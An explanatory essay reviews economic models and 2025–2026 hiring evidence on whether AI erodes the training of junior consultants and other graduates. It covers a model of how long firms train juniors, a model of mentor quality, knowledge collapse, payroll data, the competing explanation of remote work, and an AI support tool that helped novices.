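Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a junior who has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The firm therefore passes on its knowledge slowly and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. In their model, AI does basic tasks almost for free, so a junior has to know more before being useful. AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the firm a reason to keep training them.

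The outcome depends on how much a fully trained person produces compared with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained person produces *Y* a year, and the firm keeps everything the junior produces until training ends after *T* years. At any time *t*, the junior can leave and earn what they can already produce. To make staying worthwhile, the firm must hold back enough knowledge that the junior's output is only *Y*e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)), where *r* is the annual rate at which people discount future income. The firm's total takings, discounted to the start of training, are *TY*e^(−*rT*). This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, so the junior starts at *Y*/e, or about 37 per cent of a trained person's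 output.

AI changes the training only if it can do more than that 37 per cent on its own, in which case it takes over the work of the early years, when the firm would have profited from the junior. The table assumes a discount rate of 20 per cent and leaves out the cost of teaching and any increase in *Y*.

| AI's output as a share of a trained person's | Length of training | Firm's takings compared with before AI |
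|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% | 5 years | 100% |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 49% |

The firm's losses are small at first but later become large. Once its income no longer covers the cost of teaching juniors, it stops hiring them. An AI system that greatly increases what trained people produce could prevent this, because it would lower the percentage in the first column.

In the model, shorter training is a problem for the firm's profits, but the junior still ends up fully trained. That assumption may be too optimistic about judgement, because a consultant can't see ten years' worth of unusual cases in one year.

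### Learning from a worse teacher

In Ide's model, automation does harm even if every junior keeps a job. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. The best experts each hire several novices, so their methods spread from one generation to the next. When machines take over some of the routine tasks, these experts need fewer novices, and the remaining novices have to learn from less skilled experts.

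Output rises at first, because machines do the tasks better and the novices they free can support more experts. Growth then slows, because fewer people have learnt from the best. In an illustration with invented numbers, Ide reduces the novices each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. After *t* generations, output is about 1.68 × 0.84^*t* times what it would have been without the change. It is 68 per cent higher immediately, but three generations later it is slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

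The result reverses if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices, or if technology creates enough new work for novices. The model's main simplification is that people inherit their mentor's skill exactly, when in reality a bright junior can surpass a mediocre boss. Ide relaxes this assumption in an extension.

### Knowledge that nobody has a reason to produce

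*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what a whole community knows. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and people pick up some of each whenever they make the effort to learn. A consultant who investigates why one shoe shop is failing also learns a little about how high streets decline, which colleagues can use later.

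The consultant has no reason to consider how their investigating helps other people. If an AI system gives good advice about the shop, the consultant makes less effort, and the firm learns less about high streets. The next consultant then has less general knowledge to build on, gets less out of investigating, and makes even less effort. Even though each person behaves sensibly, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if people's effort responds strongly enough and AI is accurate enough.

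More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making its advice less precise. This would be hard to defend to a patient or client who needs the best answer today. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help in their model, which is easier to act on. A consulting firm could, for example, have staff write up what surprised them on each project.

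General knowledge collapses completely in the model only if AI produces none of its own. If AI produces some, that amount survives. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations, which the model omits, would change its main results. The objection is fair, because people who learnt before AI can still teach those who come after. But in Ide's model they pass on their skill only to the juniors who work with them, and AI gives them less reason to take juniors on.

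### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

All three models are theoretical, and their worst outcomes would take many years to appear. Hiring data can show sooner whether firms are taking on fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent. In other occupations it grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

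Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these figures don't show that AI is the cause. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them.

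| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| Both of these and interest rates | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Perhaps something other than AI has made it harder for graduates to find work. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, so it may affect these occupations because they employ graduates. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

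### AI or working from home

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it premature to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements, and found that the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* gives the correlation as 0.77 across 683 occupations, with management consultants and accountants near the top of both lists. Each factor alone predicts a fall in junior hiring, but when Lambert and Schindler considered them together, working from home explained the data better.

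The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Juniors' share of new hires had already fallen by about 5 percentage points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had by then only returned to roughly their position before the pandemic, and that the gap has widened ever since. Most of the gap also remained after they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home. But the measures of AI exposure and working from home are so closely related that a small change in method can shift much of the estimated effect from one to the other.

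*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. It suggests that managers hire fewer beginners because they find it harder to train people they rarely meet. If that is right, AI is less to blame for the missing jobs, but the explanation still assumes that juniors need to learn from the people they work with.

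*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't contradict the payroll figures, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a café is employed but still misses an analyst's training.

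### Consulting firms and banks in 2026

Public evidence on how consulting firms and banks changed their junior hiring and training in 2026 is mostly anecdotal. Ide cites press reports from that year that some graduates were taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide's model predicts this when leading firms need fewer juniors, but graduates also settle for less prestigious employers in any weak job market.

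The firms' statements are evidence of what they think AI can do, not of what they have done. Silicon Continent quotes McKinsey's head of technology and AI, Kate Smaje, asking "Do we need armies of business analysts creating PowerPoints?" and answering no. It adds that McKinsey's AI tool receives half a million queries a month and supposedly saves consultants 30 per cent of their research time. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* acknowledges that AI systems are taking over the research, data clean-up and preliminary analysis that used to train future leaders.

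A firm could look for the harm described in Ide's model by recording how many juniors work directly with its best seniors. Headcount alone isn't enough to detect it, because the harm can occur even if every junior still has a job.

### A tool that passed on good habits

AI does not always deprive beginners of training. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. Tsipursky reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Less experienced agents also began to communicate more like the firm's stronger performers, which may be why agents kept some of their gains when the system broke down.

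The evidence from the tool's breakdowns is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned agents to lose the tool and then followed them for months. It also comes from one kind of work at one firm. But the agents were doing their real jobs, and they had used their tool for much longer than the programmers learning a new library, who had theirs for about an hour.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes between learning from one's own experience and learning by observing others. AI can reduce the first and add to the second. The support agents probably learned in both ways, since they saw an example of a good reply and still had to deal with the customer.

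The kind of skill may have helped too. Much of a support agent's skill is knowing what to say, so a good reply shows a beginner most of what there is to learn. But a finished sales table doesn't show the graduate that someone thought to ask about the refit.

The support tool also casts doubt on one assumption in Ide's model, that a novice has to work beside an expert to acquire the expert's tacit knowledge. Software can show good habits to thousands of beginners at once, while a senior partner can supervise only a few. But the agents could learn from the tool only because the firm still had them answer customers, and beginners would not get that practice if an AI system handled customers by itself.

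Firms could create practice for juniors instead of relying on client work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI will generate realistic simulations for them to practise on, and describes this as a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". If simulated cases taught a junior as much as client work and cut the extra cost of training from 20 to 8, the firm would train anyone with more than a 27 per cent chance of staying. Someone with experience would have to think to include details such as shops that closed for a refit without anyone mentioning it.
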